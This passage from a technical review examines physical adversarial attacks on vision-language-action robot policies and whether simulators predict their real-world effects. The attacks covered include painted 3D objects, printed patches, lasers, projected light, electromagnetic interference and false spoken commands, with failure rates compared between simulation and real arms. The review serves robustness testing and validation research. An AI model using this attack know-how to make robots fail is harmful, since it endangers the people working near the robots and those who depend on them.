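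Lee and colleagues also moved the painted object during the run, or hid 40–70% of it behind other things. The policy still failed in 50–60% of runs. The attack may be resilient, as they say, but the physical failure rate was at least 50% in every condition they tested. They don't report how often the arm missed its target with no painted object present, so some of those failures could have happened anyway.

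### Changing the light in the room

Lee and colleagues tested three dim and two bright lighting levels on the real robot. Failure rates ranged from 60.0% to 73.3%, and in both settings every dim level gave a slightly lower rate than either bright one. In simulation, the mustard bottle had shown the same pattern more strongly, with failure rates of 72.2% in dim light and 84.7% in bright light. The differences on the real robot were only one or two runs in 30, so the agreement is encouraging but weakly supported.

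An LED monitor then cast changing light onto the scene. The failure rate fell to 50% in both settings, and the share of runs that ended at the painted object fell to 36.7% in A and 33.3% in B, so the changing light partly protected the policy from the attack. The simulated tests covered bright light, dim light, image noise and different backgrounds, but no light that changed during a run, so they could not have predicted this effect.

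Chance may explain some of the drop in failures. Across both settings, the policy failed in 30 of 60 runs under changing light, compared with 40 of 60 for the cube and 42 of 60 for the cylinder in ordinary light. The paper doesn't identify the object used in the lighting tests. Changing light could plausibly weaken the attack, because coloured light alters the pattern's colours and a camera on automatic settings needs time to adjust.

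In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) optimise the illumination to disrupt a VLA's normal tasks.

### Painted objects against flat patches on a Franka arm

Chen and colleagues 3D-printed ordinary and adversarial versions of a set of objects. A Franka Panda, a common research arm, had to pick them up and place them using images from a single camera, with 100 trials per task. For comparison, they tested flat patches made with Wang and colleagues' method, with and without EOT.

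| Attack | Simulation, standard test | Simulation, changed geometry | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted object | 88.1% | 80.8–88.1% | 66.8–67.6% |
| Flat patch | 100% | 67.4% (camera angle), 63.4% (object rotation) | 40.8–50.8% |
| Flat patch with EOT | – | – | 49.8–56.6% |

The flat patch was the stronger attack in the standard simulated test, but on the real arm the painted object beat it by at least 16 points. A tester who had compared the two only in the standard test would have built the weaker attack. The simulated ranking matched the real one once the researchers varied the camera angle or rotated the object.

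Lee and colleagues' simulations help to explain why. When the camera was within 10 degrees of head-on, the gripper went to their flat patch in 73.0% of runs and to their painted 3D object in 78.0%. At 70–90 degrees, the figures were 10.6% and 34.2%. Unlike a flat patch, a solid object always has some painted surface facing the camera.

The Franka results are therefore the best support among these five studies for a ranking claim, although the ranking covers only three attacks. The paper doesn't state how many tasks the real test included. All six real percentages are multiples of 0.2, which would fit five tasks of 100 trials each. The painted object's lead of at least 10 points over the patch with EOT could be due to chance if each figure came from only 100 trials, but that would be unlikely with 500.

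The evidence for the rate claim is weaker. For painted objects, the real figures are 13 to 21 points below the simulated ones, but the paper's main text doesn't identify the VLA that controlled the real arm or give its failure rate with the ordinary printed objects. The simulated 88.1% is OpenVLA's average over the LIBERO tasks. The real test used different tasks and probably a different policy, since a VLA usually needs further training before it can control a particular laboratory's arm. The controls with plain colours and random noise were run only in simulation.

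### The drop from 100% to 43%

Wang and colleagues used a UR10e, an industrial arm, with one fixed over-the-shoulder webcam. They mention three tasks in the main paper but list four in the supplement: putting a carrot on a plate, putting corn on a plate, putting a carrot into a bowl and turning a pot upright. The patch caused failure in 43% of trials on average. If that means 43 of 100 trials, the 95% interval is 34–53%.

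The fall from 100% in simulation to 43% on real robots is often cited as a measure of the gap between simulation and reality, but it mostly compares a digitally pasted patch with a printed one, on different tasks. According to the supplement, the researchers pasted the simulated patch into each image at a fixed pixel position, without distortion, where it covered neither the robot nor the objects. This involved very little rendering, so lighting, lens, printer and viewing angle could not affect the patch. A proper renderer might have predicted a figure much closer to 43%.

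In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the same kind of patch lost a third of its effect when they changed the camera angle or rotated the object. On their real arm, it caused failure in 40.8–50.8% of trials. Two laboratories with different arms got similar figures, which makes it more credible that such patches work outside a simulator, even if neither figure is a precise estimate.

Wang and colleagues tested only tasks that the VLA already performed successfully. This makes sense for showing that a weakness exists, because we can learn little about a patch from a task the robot usually fails. But it also limits the result to tasks the VLA is good at.

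Selecting tasks the policy has already completed doesn't guarantee that it would never fail without the patch. A policy that succeeds at a task 85% of the time has a 61% chance (0.85³) of succeeding three times in a row. If a researcher accepted the task on that basis, the policy would still fail in 15% of the attacked trials even if the patch had no effect. The supplement doesn't say how many successes a task needed, but ordinary failures are unlikely to account for most of the 43%.

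### A universal patch with very few real runs

*When Robots Obey the Patch*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, reports its results in columns headed "simulated" and "physical". As in Wang and colleagues' paper, the "physical" runs took place in a simulator, using patches computed from recordings of real robots.

Those patches transferred unevenly to VLAs that the researchers had not used to optimise them. They made one version of OpenVLA fail in 59.8% of simulated runs and another in 38.5%. The π0 policy failed in 16.5%, compared with 8% without a patch. Patches computed from simulated images produced failure rates of 94.3%, 56.5% and 14.0% on the same three models, respectively.

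The supplement describes the real-robot test in one paragraph. The test covered three tasks (grasping, placing and manipulating an object), repeated three times with the patch in different positions, and every attacked run failed. The wording could mean nine runs or three, so the 95% interval for the failure rate is either 70–100% or 44–100%. The supplement rightly calls the test qualitative. The test supports the claim that the attack can work on a real robot, but not much else, because the supplement doesn't identify the robot or the VLA, or give a failure rate for normal runs.

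The supplement also gives two reasons why "physical" attacks are weaker than simulated ones: real scenes are more cluttered and blurred, and on a real robot, movement smoothing can partly make up for a bad decision. The second reason can't explain the gap in the tables, since those tests didn't use a real robot. In the few runs that did use one, the attack succeeded every time.

### Recording the disturbance before simulating it

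Researchers usually design an attack in a simulator and then build it. *Phantom Menace* instead uses an order it calls "Real-Sim-Real". For the laser attack, the researchers first shone a laser into a real camera and recorded the resulting pattern. They then blended the pattern into simulated robots' camera images at three strengths and measured how much it harmed four VLAs. Finally, they attacked a real Franka arm using the settings found in simulation.

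Researchers who record a laser through a lens before simulating it don't have to guess how it will look. But only two of the six camera attacks, the laser and the projector, began with new recordings. The researchers based the other four on effects or simulation methods described in earlier work, such as the purple stripes that appear when electromagnetic interference corrupts lines of an image.

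The recording also leaves open how the pattern combines with the scene. For the laser, the simulation used a weighted average:

$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha P$$

I is the normal image, P is the recorded pattern, and α is 0.9 at the strongest setting. Suppose the table has a pixel value of 100, the block on it 200 and the laser pattern 250. The weighted average is 235 for the table and 245 for the block, which leaves a faint outline that a neural network could detect. In a real camera, laser light adds to the light from the scene. If both pixels reach the maximum of 255, the block is indistinguishable from the table.

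The real task was to pick up and place a block. The next table compares success rates for two policies, π0 and its variant π0-FAST. The simulated figures are averages over the four LIBERO suites at the strongest setting.

| Disturbance | π0, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, simulated | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10/10 | 86% | 10/10 |
| Laser into the camera | 53% | 0/10 | 61% | 0/10 |
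| Projected light | 91% | 1/10 | 84% | 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic colour stripes | 93% | 6/10 | 84% | 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic image truncation | 76% | 0/10 | 76% | 0/10 |
| Laser colour stripes | 76% | 3/10 | 78% | 0/10 |
| Blur caused by ultrasound | 61% | 1/10 | 68% | 0/10 |
| False spoken command | 78% | 9/10 | 86% | 9/10 |

The paper finds "strong alignment between physical and simulation conclusions", which fairly describes the results for spoken commands. False commands did little harm to these two policies in simulation or on the real robots. A version of OpenVLA failed almost completely in simulation and then failed in all ten real runs. A spoken command reaches the policy as text, so simulating the attack doesn't require accurate lighting or camera optics.

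The simulation poorly predicted how the camera attacks would affect real performance. Projected light lowered π0's success rate by three points in simulation, but in reality it cut π0's successes from ten of ten runs to one of ten. If the projector had no effect, a split that extreme would occur about once in 8,000 experiments. A tester who relied on the simulation alone would have wrongly concluded that π0 had no serious weakness to projected light. In simulation, the two policies were also about equally robust to the camera attacks, but in reality π0 completed 11 of 60 attacked runs and π0-FAST completed none.

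Some of the mismatch may have arisen because the real disturbances were stronger than the simulated ones, since a blending weight of 0.9 doesn't correspond to any particular laser power or projector brightness. Comparing camera images saved during the real attacks with the simulated images would have tested this. The policies had also learned the real task from only an hour of demonstrations, which may have left them with less margin for error than they had in LIBERO. Ten successes without an attack don't show how close a policy is to failing.

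Of the five studies, *Phantom Menace* has the clearest evidence that its attacks work on a real robot, because it reports ten normal runs for every policy. It also gives the strongest reason not to rely on simulated success rates.

### Why a small drop doesn't validate the simulator

Lee and colleagues call the difference between their simulated and real results a "slight performance degradation". Even when such a drop really is small, it is poor evidence that the simulator is roughly right and the real world a little harder for the attack to work in, though readers often take it that way.

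One reason is that a raw failure rate includes failures the attack didn't cause. If the policy fails in a share c of normal runs and a share f of attacked runs, and the attack never turns a failure into a success, then the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils is

$$e = \frac{f-c}{1-c}$$

Lee and colleagues simulated only starting positions from which the policy could succeed, so c was about zero in simulation and the simulated 83.0% for the cube in setting B directly estimates e. On the real robot, f was 60.0% and c is unknown. The real e would be 60% if c was also zero, 43% if c was 30%, and 20% if c was 50%. The gap between simulation and reality could therefore range from 23 points to more than 60, depending on c.

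Errors can also cancel out. Suppose dull ink weakens a pattern, lowering the real policy's failure rate by 30 points, while an unfamiliar table raises it by 25. The real rate will be only five points below the simulated one, so the simulator will look accurate. A better printer would then raise the real failure rate well above the prediction.

High simulated rates make a drop on real robots almost inevitable, because a rate of 83% can rise by at most 17 points but fall by as many as 83. Lee and colleagues' four simulated rates span less than five points, while the real ones span almost 17. Guessing the simulator's average of 83.4% for every object and setting would have been wrong by 15 points on average, as were the simulator's four separate predictions.

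A simulator's results are more trustworthy when it predicts a difference that then appears on the robot. Chen and colleagues' simulation with changed geometry correctly predicted that the painted object would outperform the flat patch. Agreement is much less informative when failure rates are high both in simulation and on the robot.

### What an unoptimised patch can do

Dai and colleagues' noise-covered bowl harmed one policy far more than another. The harm from a random surface can also vary between tasks, as Liu, Lin and colleagues found in *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026). They placed a 25 cm square patch under an object in simulated LIBERO tasks and ran FastWAM, a policy of a type that combines choosing actions with predicting how the scene will change. These are its success rates, from 100 runs per suite and condition, with one of their two optimised patches:

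| LIBERO suite | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 93% | 42% | 9% |
| Spatial | 98% | 55% | 58% |
| Object | 96% | 69% | 10% |
| Goal | 95% | 83% | 64% |

In the Spatial tasks, the optimised patch cut success by 40 points, and a random patch cut it by at least as much. In the Object tasks, most of the drop came from the optimised pattern. Random patches had little effect on a second policy, LaWAM, whose average success rate was 99.0% without a patch, 92.3% with a random one and 41.8% with the optimised one.

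None of the four studies with printed surfaces reports a real failure rate for a plain or random surface in its main results. The studies show that something the researchers placed in front of the robot made it fail, but it is less clear how much of the effect required an optimised pattern. Whether the pattern had to be optimised may matter little to someone guarding a warehouse against sabotage. But if a random patch has a similar effect, the robot's owner should expect ordinary stickers and packaging to cause failures even without an attacker.

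### Attacks that nobody reports

Published results may also be a favourable selection. Reporting only the best of several printed textures exaggerates its effect, as it does in simulation. The distortion is larger if researchers treat designs that do nothing as printing faults and leave them out. The papers on printed surfaces don't report in their main text how many designs were printed before the ones they present, so a reader can't correct for this.

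Unlike the other papers, *Phantom Menace* includes attacks that barely worked in its table of real results. Under the false spoken command, π0 and π0-FAST each succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Blocking the microphone, which deprived the robot of its instruction, reduced one OpenVLA version's successes only from eight in ten to seven.

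## Whether simulators rank policies and disturbances as reality does

Researchers have compared simulated and real runs far more often for ordinary changes in light, viewpoint and surfaces than for attacks. Three of the studies report about 800, 1,115 and more than 500 real runs. Most of this evidence concerns rankings, either of policies or of disturbances. A tester may want to know whether policy A copes with dim light better than policy B, or whether a shifted camera harms policy A more than dim light does. A simulator can rank policies correctly but disturbances incorrectly, or the reverse.

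### Three measures of agreement

Li and colleagues compared SIMPLER, their set of simulated scenes, with two common robot set-ups. To make the images realistic, they put a photograph of the real room behind the simulated robot and objects, then recoloured the objects and the arm to match photographs. In one task, a real Google robot tried to pick up an empty Coke can 75 times with each policy. The policies included RT-1, an early Google robot policy, saved at three stages of training.

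| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}$$

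R_i and S_i are the real and simulated success rates of policy i, and a bar marks an average. For the Coke can, r is 0.976, close to the maximum of 1.

For Spearman's rank correlation, only the order matters. The best real policy came third in simulation and the third-best came first, so the rank differences are 2, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6 \times 8}{6 \times 35} = 0.77$$

This looks much worse, but the three policies in question were within seven points of each other in reality, and 75 attempts each can't establish which of them is best. Li and colleagues therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights each mistake by the real difference between the two policies:

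$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j V_{ij}$$

V_ij is |R_i − R_j| if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. N is the number of policies. For the Coke can, the largest V_ij values for the top three policies are 0.067, 0.054 and 0.067, and the other three policies are ranked correctly. The MMRV is therefore 0.188 / 6, or 0.031, where 0 would be a perfect score.

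Spearman and MMRV help assess claims about ranking. Pearson adds some information about whether a large lead in simulation means a large lead in reality. None of the three supports existence or absence claims, or claims about a failure rate. A failure-rate claim requires the plain difference between the simulated and real rates.

### The first validations

In 2024, Pumacay and colleagues compared simulated and real results for four tasks and reported a mean R² of 0.614. R² is the share of variation accounted for by a straight-line fit, and 0.614 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.78. Agreement was strongest for disturbances such as table colour and light colour, with R² between 0.74 and 0.94. It was weaker for table texture, camera position and the colour of the handled object, with R² between 0.46 and 0.52.

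These figures don't measure how well a simulator predicts the behaviour of a given policy, because Pumacay and colleagues trained one model on simulated demonstrations and another on real ones. They also calculated R² from success rates on different tasks. If setting up chess pieces is harder than sliding a block, both in simulation and in reality, R² will be high even if the simulator is wrong about the effect of a new table colour.

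Li and colleagues tested disturbances more directly, using two versions of RT-1. One had trained on unaltered images and the other on randomly altered ones, a method called augmentation. The table shows the average size of the change in success rate, in percentage points:

| Disturbance | No augmentation, simulated | No augmentation, real | Augmentation, simulated | Augmentation, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
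| Background | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Lighting | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Extra objects | 8.0 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Table texture | 14.4 | 38.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Camera position | 47.3 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 37.5 |

Changes in camera position and table texture did the most harm both in simulation and in reality, and changes in lighting did little. For the policy without augmentation, the simulator ranked all five disturbances correctly, so the MMRV was 0. Yet it predicted a change of 14 points for a new table texture, when the real change was 39.

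The simulator also reversed the effect of augmentation on sensitivity to table texture. In simulation, the augmented policy was slightly more sensitive than the unaugmented one (18.9 against 14.4 points), but in reality it was much less sensitive (16.7 against 38.9). A developer who relied on the simulator might have concluded that augmentation didn't help with new tables. The real-world figures come from an earlier study, so task differences may explain part of the mismatch.

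The table also doesn't show the direction of each change. In simulation, both darker and brighter light raised the success rate of the policy without augmentation on both tasks. A simulator could therefore correctly predict how much new lighting changes the success rate but be wrong about whether it rises or falls.

### Nearly 800 pairs in REALM

*REALM* (December 2025) used a more modern simulator and newer policies. The researchers ran GR00T N1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA, and two versions of π0 on seven tasks with five visual and behavioural disturbances. They tuned the friction and inertia of the simulated arm's joints until the arm closely followed recorded movements of the real one. They scored progress through the stages of a task rather than counting successes. For example, a policy that reaches, grasps and lifts an object but never brings it to the container has completed three of the five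 stages and scores 0.6.

The p-value for the correlation between real and simulated progress was below 0.001 overall and for each disturbance. This is strong evidence that the two are related, but predictions could still be imprecise. If each data point is one policy on one task, there are 21 points per disturbance, and any correlation above about 0.67 would give a p-value that low. With nearly 800 pairs in total, there are also only six to eight runs for each combination of policy, task and disturbance.

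In a separate test of image quality, the researchers replayed one robot movement in reality and in simulation and compared which parts of the images π0 attended to. The similarity was 0.85 out of 1. This is encouraging, though a comparison between two real recordings would have helped interpret the figure.

The researchers then ran about 4,000 simulated trials per policy with 15 disturbances. They measured each disturbance's effect as the root-mean-square change in average progress across policies and tasks. Blur and contrast had the smallest effect, followed by lighting, while moving the camera had a clearly larger one. All the purely visual disturbances scored at least 0.12. But each average came from 25 runs, and chance alone would produce a score of about 0.10 if progress in single runs had a standard deviation of 0.35. The mildest disturbances may therefore have had almost no effect.

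### Five policies in three simulators

The most direct comparison of simulators dates from June 2026. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) ran the same five VLAs on matching tasks in VLA-Arena, SIMPLER, REALM and the real world. There were nine table-top tasks, although SIMPLER lacked two of them. The disturbances were of four kinds:

- visual changes, meaning blur, contrast and the colour and condition of the light
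- changes in layout
- reworded instructions
- unfamiliar objects to handle

Each policy had 20 simulated runs and five real runs per task and disturbance, which came to 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs in total. These are the Spearman correlations with reality, with the average MMRV in the last column:

| Simulator | Visual | Layout | Instructions | New objects | Average | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
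| VLA-Arena | 0.000 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.200 | – | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| REALM | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.030 |

REALM did best on average, but not for every kind of disturbance. VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real tests when the instructions changed, but its ranking under visual changes did not correlate with the real one.

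The visual results are easy to check by hand. The policies were π0 (A), π0-FAST (B), π0.5 (C), GR00T N1.6 (D) and GR00T N1.7 (E). From best to worst, the real order was E, C, A, D, B, and REALM's was C, E, B, A, D. Policies A, C, D and E are each one place out, and B is two places out:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\,(1+1+1+1+4)}{5 \times 24} = 0.6$$

The difference between SIMPLER and REALM under visual changes is too small to mean anything. Five policies can be ranked in 120 orders, and 21 of those orders would score 0.6 or better, so a random order would match or beat REALM's score 17.5% of the time and SIMPLER's 0.7 about 12% of the time. Swapping A and B, which were next to each other in REALM's order, would have raised its score from 0.6 to 0.8.

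The real-world ranking is uncertain too. Nine tasks with five runs each give 45 real runs per policy and disturbance, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The margin for the difference between two policies is about 21 points.

MMRV gives a clearer picture of the visual results. It was 0.188 for VLA-Arena, 0.102 for SIMPLER and 0.046 for REALM, so REALM made the least serious mistakes even though SIMPLER had the higher rank correlation. These values also reveal roughly how far apart the policies were in reality. Multiplying REALM's value by five gives the sum of each policy's worst mistake:

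$$2(E-C) + 2(A-B) + (D-B) = 0.23$$

Each letter now stands for that policy's real success rate. The top two policies, E and C, were therefore at most 11.5 points apart, and so were the best and worst of the other three. Writing out the same sum for VLA-Arena and subtracting this one leaves

$$2(E-C) + 3(C-A) = 0.71$$

which puts the gap between C and A at 16 to 24 points. In effect, the real trials separated a better pair of policies from a weaker group of three, and couldn't establish much about the order within either group. REALM got the two groups right. SIMPLER put D ahead of C, and VLA-Arena put the best real policy fourth.

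### Which disturbance does the most harm

The same study also tested whether the simulators ranked the disturbances correctly. For each policy, the researchers rescaled its success rates S so that the mildest disturbance d scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1:

$$I_d=\frac{S_{max}-S_d}{S_{max}-S_{min}}$$

If a policy succeeds in 60% of runs with visual changes, 50% with reworded instructions, 35% with a new layout and 20% with new objects, the four scores are 0, 0.25, 0.625 and 1. Averaged over the five policies, the scores were:

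| Setting | Visual | Instructions | Layout | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.008 | 0.241 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.473 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.297 |
| SIMPLER | 0.540 | 0.340 | 0.670 | – |

On the real robot, visual changes were the mildest disturbance for nearly every policy. In SIMPLER they did more harm than reworded instructions and nearly as much as a new layout. Someone who relied on SIMPLER might have focused on making a policy robust to blur and coloured light when new objects were the bigger problem on the real robot. The study doesn't isolate the cause. The real camera may have reduced the effect of lighting changes by adjusting its exposure and white balance, and SIMPLER's images may have already differed from the policies' training images before any blur was added.

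Visual changes may have lowered success rates despite the score of 0.008, because the formula compares disturbances only with each other. If the policy in the example above succeeded in 95% of undisturbed runs, visual changes would lower its success rate by 35 percentage points and still score 0. The visual category also left out camera position and surface materials, two of the changes that matter most in rendered tests. REALM's close match is therefore little evidence of how well it would predict the effect of repainting a bottle.

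### Tuning the policies to the simulator

A policy trained on real images may do badly in a simulator just because the images look unfamiliar. To reduce this problem, the June comparison briefly trained the policies on demonstrations recorded in REALM, then repeated the simulated tests. The average Spearman correlation with reality rose from 0.700 to 0.875, MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015, and the average error in the sensitivity scores fell from 0.110 to 0.041. Some policies succeeded less often at stacking cubes after this training, so the better agreement didn't come simply from better performance.

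Extra training with ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement with reality. With 20, the ranking of policies was still reasonable, but the sensitivity scores matched reality less well than with no extra training. The researchers suspect that the policies had started to memorise the simulated tasks and so reacted less to changes such as reworded instructions. They chose the best amount using the same real runs that they then used to report the improvement, so the gain may be smaller with new policies or tasks.

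A more basic problem is that fine-tuning changes the policy. Testing five policies on nine tasks with five runs each takes 225 real runs per condition. The 1,115 real runs are enough for about five conditions, with none left for a second set using the tuned policies. The higher correlation therefore seems to compare tuned policies in simulation with different versions of them on the real robot.

Training policies on rendered images before testing them may be acceptable for choosing between them, provided that they all get the same extra training and it does little more than get them used to such images. It is riskier for finding weaknesses, because a policy could learn to ignore a highlight that would still mislead the original version, or to depend on a detail that appears only in simulation. If the tuned policy fails beside a shiny bottle, the tester should try the original policy on photographs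 of that bottle before concluding that the deployed robot has the same weakness. Alternatively, the tester could deploy the tuned policy, after checking that it works as well on the real robot as the original did.

### Scenes rebuilt from real ones

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds simulated scenes from videos of real ones. A person films the scene for two to five minutes, and software reconstructs it using a form of Gaussian splatting that represents the scene as flat discs. Images are rendered from the discs, and a surface extracted from them lets simulated objects collide with the table. Unlike SIMPLER, which pastes in a fixed photograph, this method can render the view from a moving wrist camera. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of work and usually less than an hour in total.

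The researchers built six scenes at two universities and tested π0.5 and several older VLAs, with 20 real runs and 50 simulated runs per policy and scene. The Pearson correlation between real and simulated progress averaged 0.9 across the scenes. The lowest was 0.81, which is not significant at the usual 5% level because with only five policies a correlation has to exceed about 0.88. The scores also correlated at 0.98 with those from RoboArena, a large real-world comparison of robot policies.

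LIBERO did much worse. After training on LIBERO's own demonstrations, nearly all the policies succeeded in 90–95% of its simulated runs, so their scores were too close to rank them, even though their real performance ranged from poor to good.

PolaRiS also depended on extra training, without which the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. Jain and colleagues mixed 10% simulated data into the original real data and trained each policy for 1,000 steps. The simulated demonstrations came from 15 other scenes with different objects, so a tester doesn't need to record new ones for each scene. As in the June comparison, too much of this training worsened the agreement.

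To find the cause of the initial mismatch, Jain and colleagues combined parts of the simulator with a real robot. π0-FAST performed no worse when it received real camera images but the arm followed the simulator's movements. When it received rendered images while the arm moved normally, its performance fell by about 25% across three tasks. The experiment was small and tested only one policy, but it suggests that the remaining errors came mostly from the images, even in scenes rebuilt from video of the real place.

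*ROBOSNAP* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds scenes from a single photograph and uses a generative model to fill in whatever the photograph doesn't show, so parts of the result are informed guesses. Across ten tasks with π0.5, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.887 and an MMRV of 0.0066. These figures measure how well the simulator ranks tasks by difficulty, rather than policies or disturbances. Despite the near-zero MMRV, the simulator had a large error on one task, where the policy succeeded in 73.3% of simulated runs and 50.0% of real ones.

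Zhang and colleagues' real-robot results are more useful for judging disturbances. Policies trained only on real demonstrations had these average success rates across the ten tasks, with 30 runs per task and condition:

| Condition | Real success |
|---|---|
| No change | 32.7% |
| Different background objects | 29.0% |
| Different lighting | 26.3% |
| Different table texture | 25.7% |
| Target object moved up to 10 cm | 16.7% |
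| Camera moved | 13.3% |
| Arm started in a different position | 5.7% |

Moving the camera hurt performance about three times as much as changing the lighting. The simulated tests covered only the undisturbed tasks, so it is unknown whether the rebuilt scenes would have predicted this ranking.

### Editing photographs instead of rendering

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, edited photographs from the robot's own cameras instead of rendering the scene. An image generator made four versions of each edit from instructions such as "add a person close to the table". A second model then picked the most accurate version or rejected all four.

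Instead of running the policy on these images to see where the arm would go, the method measures how unfamiliar they are to the policy. Inside the policy, each image becomes a list of numbers φ(o). The basic score compares this list with those of ordinary images o_i and takes the distance to the nearest one:

$$s(o)=\min_i\left(1-\frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\lVert\phi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(o_i)\rVert}\right)$$

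In the experiments, an image's score was its average distance to several near neighbours. The method flags an image as abnormal if its score exceeds a threshold, and predicts that the success rate will equal the share of images it doesn't flag. If the policy succeeds 65% of the time under normal conditions, the method sets the threshold so that 35% of images from those conditions exceed it. If 90% of the images with an edited table height exceed that threshold, the predicted success rate is 10%.

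The researchers checked the predictions in more than 500 real trials of two policies under twelve changed conditions. On average, the predicted success rate was off by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would reduce success much more than having a person stand nearby. In the real trials, the new height cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference.

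An average error of 19 points is large for a prediction of success rates. If the real rates were spread evenly between 10% and 65%, guessing the midpoint every time would give an average error of only about 14 points. The predictions are more useful for choosing where to collect new training data. When Majumdar and colleagues added demonstrations from the three conditions with the worst predictions, success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. It also rose two- to fivefold in some conditions for which they had collected no data, so part of the gain may have come from more varied demonstrations.

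Editing a real image preserves the camera's noise, lens effects and colours in the unchanged parts. However, the generator doesn't calculate how light would reflect from a new object, and it edits each camera's image separately, so two views of the same added object may not match. The method also uses only images from the start of a run, so it can't show how errors build up as the run continues.

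### When to trust a simulated ranking

The case for using simulators is strongest when the policies differ widely. In three tasks with the Google robot, SIMPLER's average correlation with real success was 0.924. Ranking the same policies by their errors on recorded demonstrations gave a correlation of 0.308. A simulator can help a developer tell one good policy from several bad ones at little cost.

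Simulation has also correctly predicted which of two policies a surface change would hurt more, before anyone tested the change on a real robot. Li and colleagues noticed that Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colours of the simulated arm. Its success with the Coke can ranged from 0% to 29.3% depending on the colours, while that of RT-1-X stayed between 50.7% and 65.3%. When they then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success fell from 29.3% to 0%, and that of RT-1-X from 76.0% to 52.0%. Octo-Base lost all its success and RT-1-X lost about a third. In percentage points, though, the losses were similar (29 and 24), and the simulated results had suggested a much smaller loss for RT-1-X.

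The main argument against relying on these correlations is that differences in the policies' overall quality can produce most of the agreement between simulation and reality. Without the two weakest policies, Octo-Base and the barely trained RT-1, the Coke-can correlation drops from 0.976 to about 0.62. Developers often choose between policies as similar as the remaining four, such as two recent versions of the same VLA.

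Differences in overall policy quality can also hide a simulator's errors about disturbances. In the June comparison, REALM ranked the five policies in the same order under visual changes, reworded instructions and new objects. Using the order C, E, A, B, D for every disturbance would have given an average Spearman correlation of 0.825 with reality, higher than any of the three simulators achieved before fine-tuning. Picking such a good order takes hindsight, but REALM itself produced it for changes in layout. A high score in this kind of test therefore doesn't show that a simulator can predict how a disturbance affects a particular policy.

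Testers can remove much of this effect by measuring how far each policy's success rate moves from its undisturbed level in simulation and in reality, then comparing the two changes. If dim light lowers policy A's success rate by 5 points in simulation and 30 on the real robot, the error is 25 points, however well the simulator ranks A against other policies. Reporting the largest such error alongside the average would have exposed SIMPLER's mistake about table texture, which was not reflected in its MMRV of 0. Optimised attacks would still need separate real trials.

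## Designing the real trials that validate a rendered test

To validate a rendered test, testers put the painted bottle in front of the real robot and a rendered copy in front of the simulated one, under matching conditions, and compare how much each bottle worsens performance. They should make most of the design decisions before the first run, because someone who has seen the results can usually find a comparison that makes the simulator look more accurate than it is.

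### The claim and the number to compare

The claim should be specific enough for someone else to test. For example, it could be that the policy misses the can at least 40 percentage points more often beside the painted bottle than beside a control bottle when the arm starts 25–80 cm away, the bottle stands 5–20 cm from the can and the table receives 200–800 lux. The tester also records the policy version, the camera and its settings, and the paper and varnish on the bottle. Conditions outside these ranges, such as a 5,000-lux spotlight on the bottle, would need their own trials.

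The number to compare between simulation and reality is the attack's added failure:

$$\Delta = F_{optimised} - F_{control}$$

F is the failure rate with each bottle. Suppose the real arm fails in 65% of runs beside the painted bottle and 15% beside the control, while the simulated arm fails in 84% and 6%. The added failure is 50 points in reality and 78 in simulation, so the simulator overstates the attack by 28 points. Comparing only the failure rates beside the painted bottle would put the error at 19 points, because it ignores that the real arm fails 9 points more often than the simulated arm beside the control.

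The control failure rate limits how much added failure an attack can cause. If the real arm misses the can in 60% of control runs, an attack can add at most 40 percentage points. When control failure rates are high or differ greatly between simulation and the real world, testers should also report the share of otherwise successful runs that fail under the attack.

### A pass threshold set in advance

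The threshold is the largest gap between real and simulated added failure that the tester can accept, and it depends on how the result will be used. A gap of 15 points may not matter to someone choosing which of two patterns to print, but it could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to let people work next to the robot.

A simulator should pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap between simulated and real performance lies within the tolerance. A common mistake is to pass it when the trials show no significant difference from reality. With ten real runs, the uncertainty is so large that almost any simulator would pass under that rule, and a tester could make a pass more likely by running fewer trials.

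Suppose a tester runs both bottles under n = 60 conditions. The arm fails only beside the painted bottle in b = 33 of them, only beside the control in c = 3, and beside both in 6. The added failure is (33 − 3)/60, or 50 points, and its margin of error is

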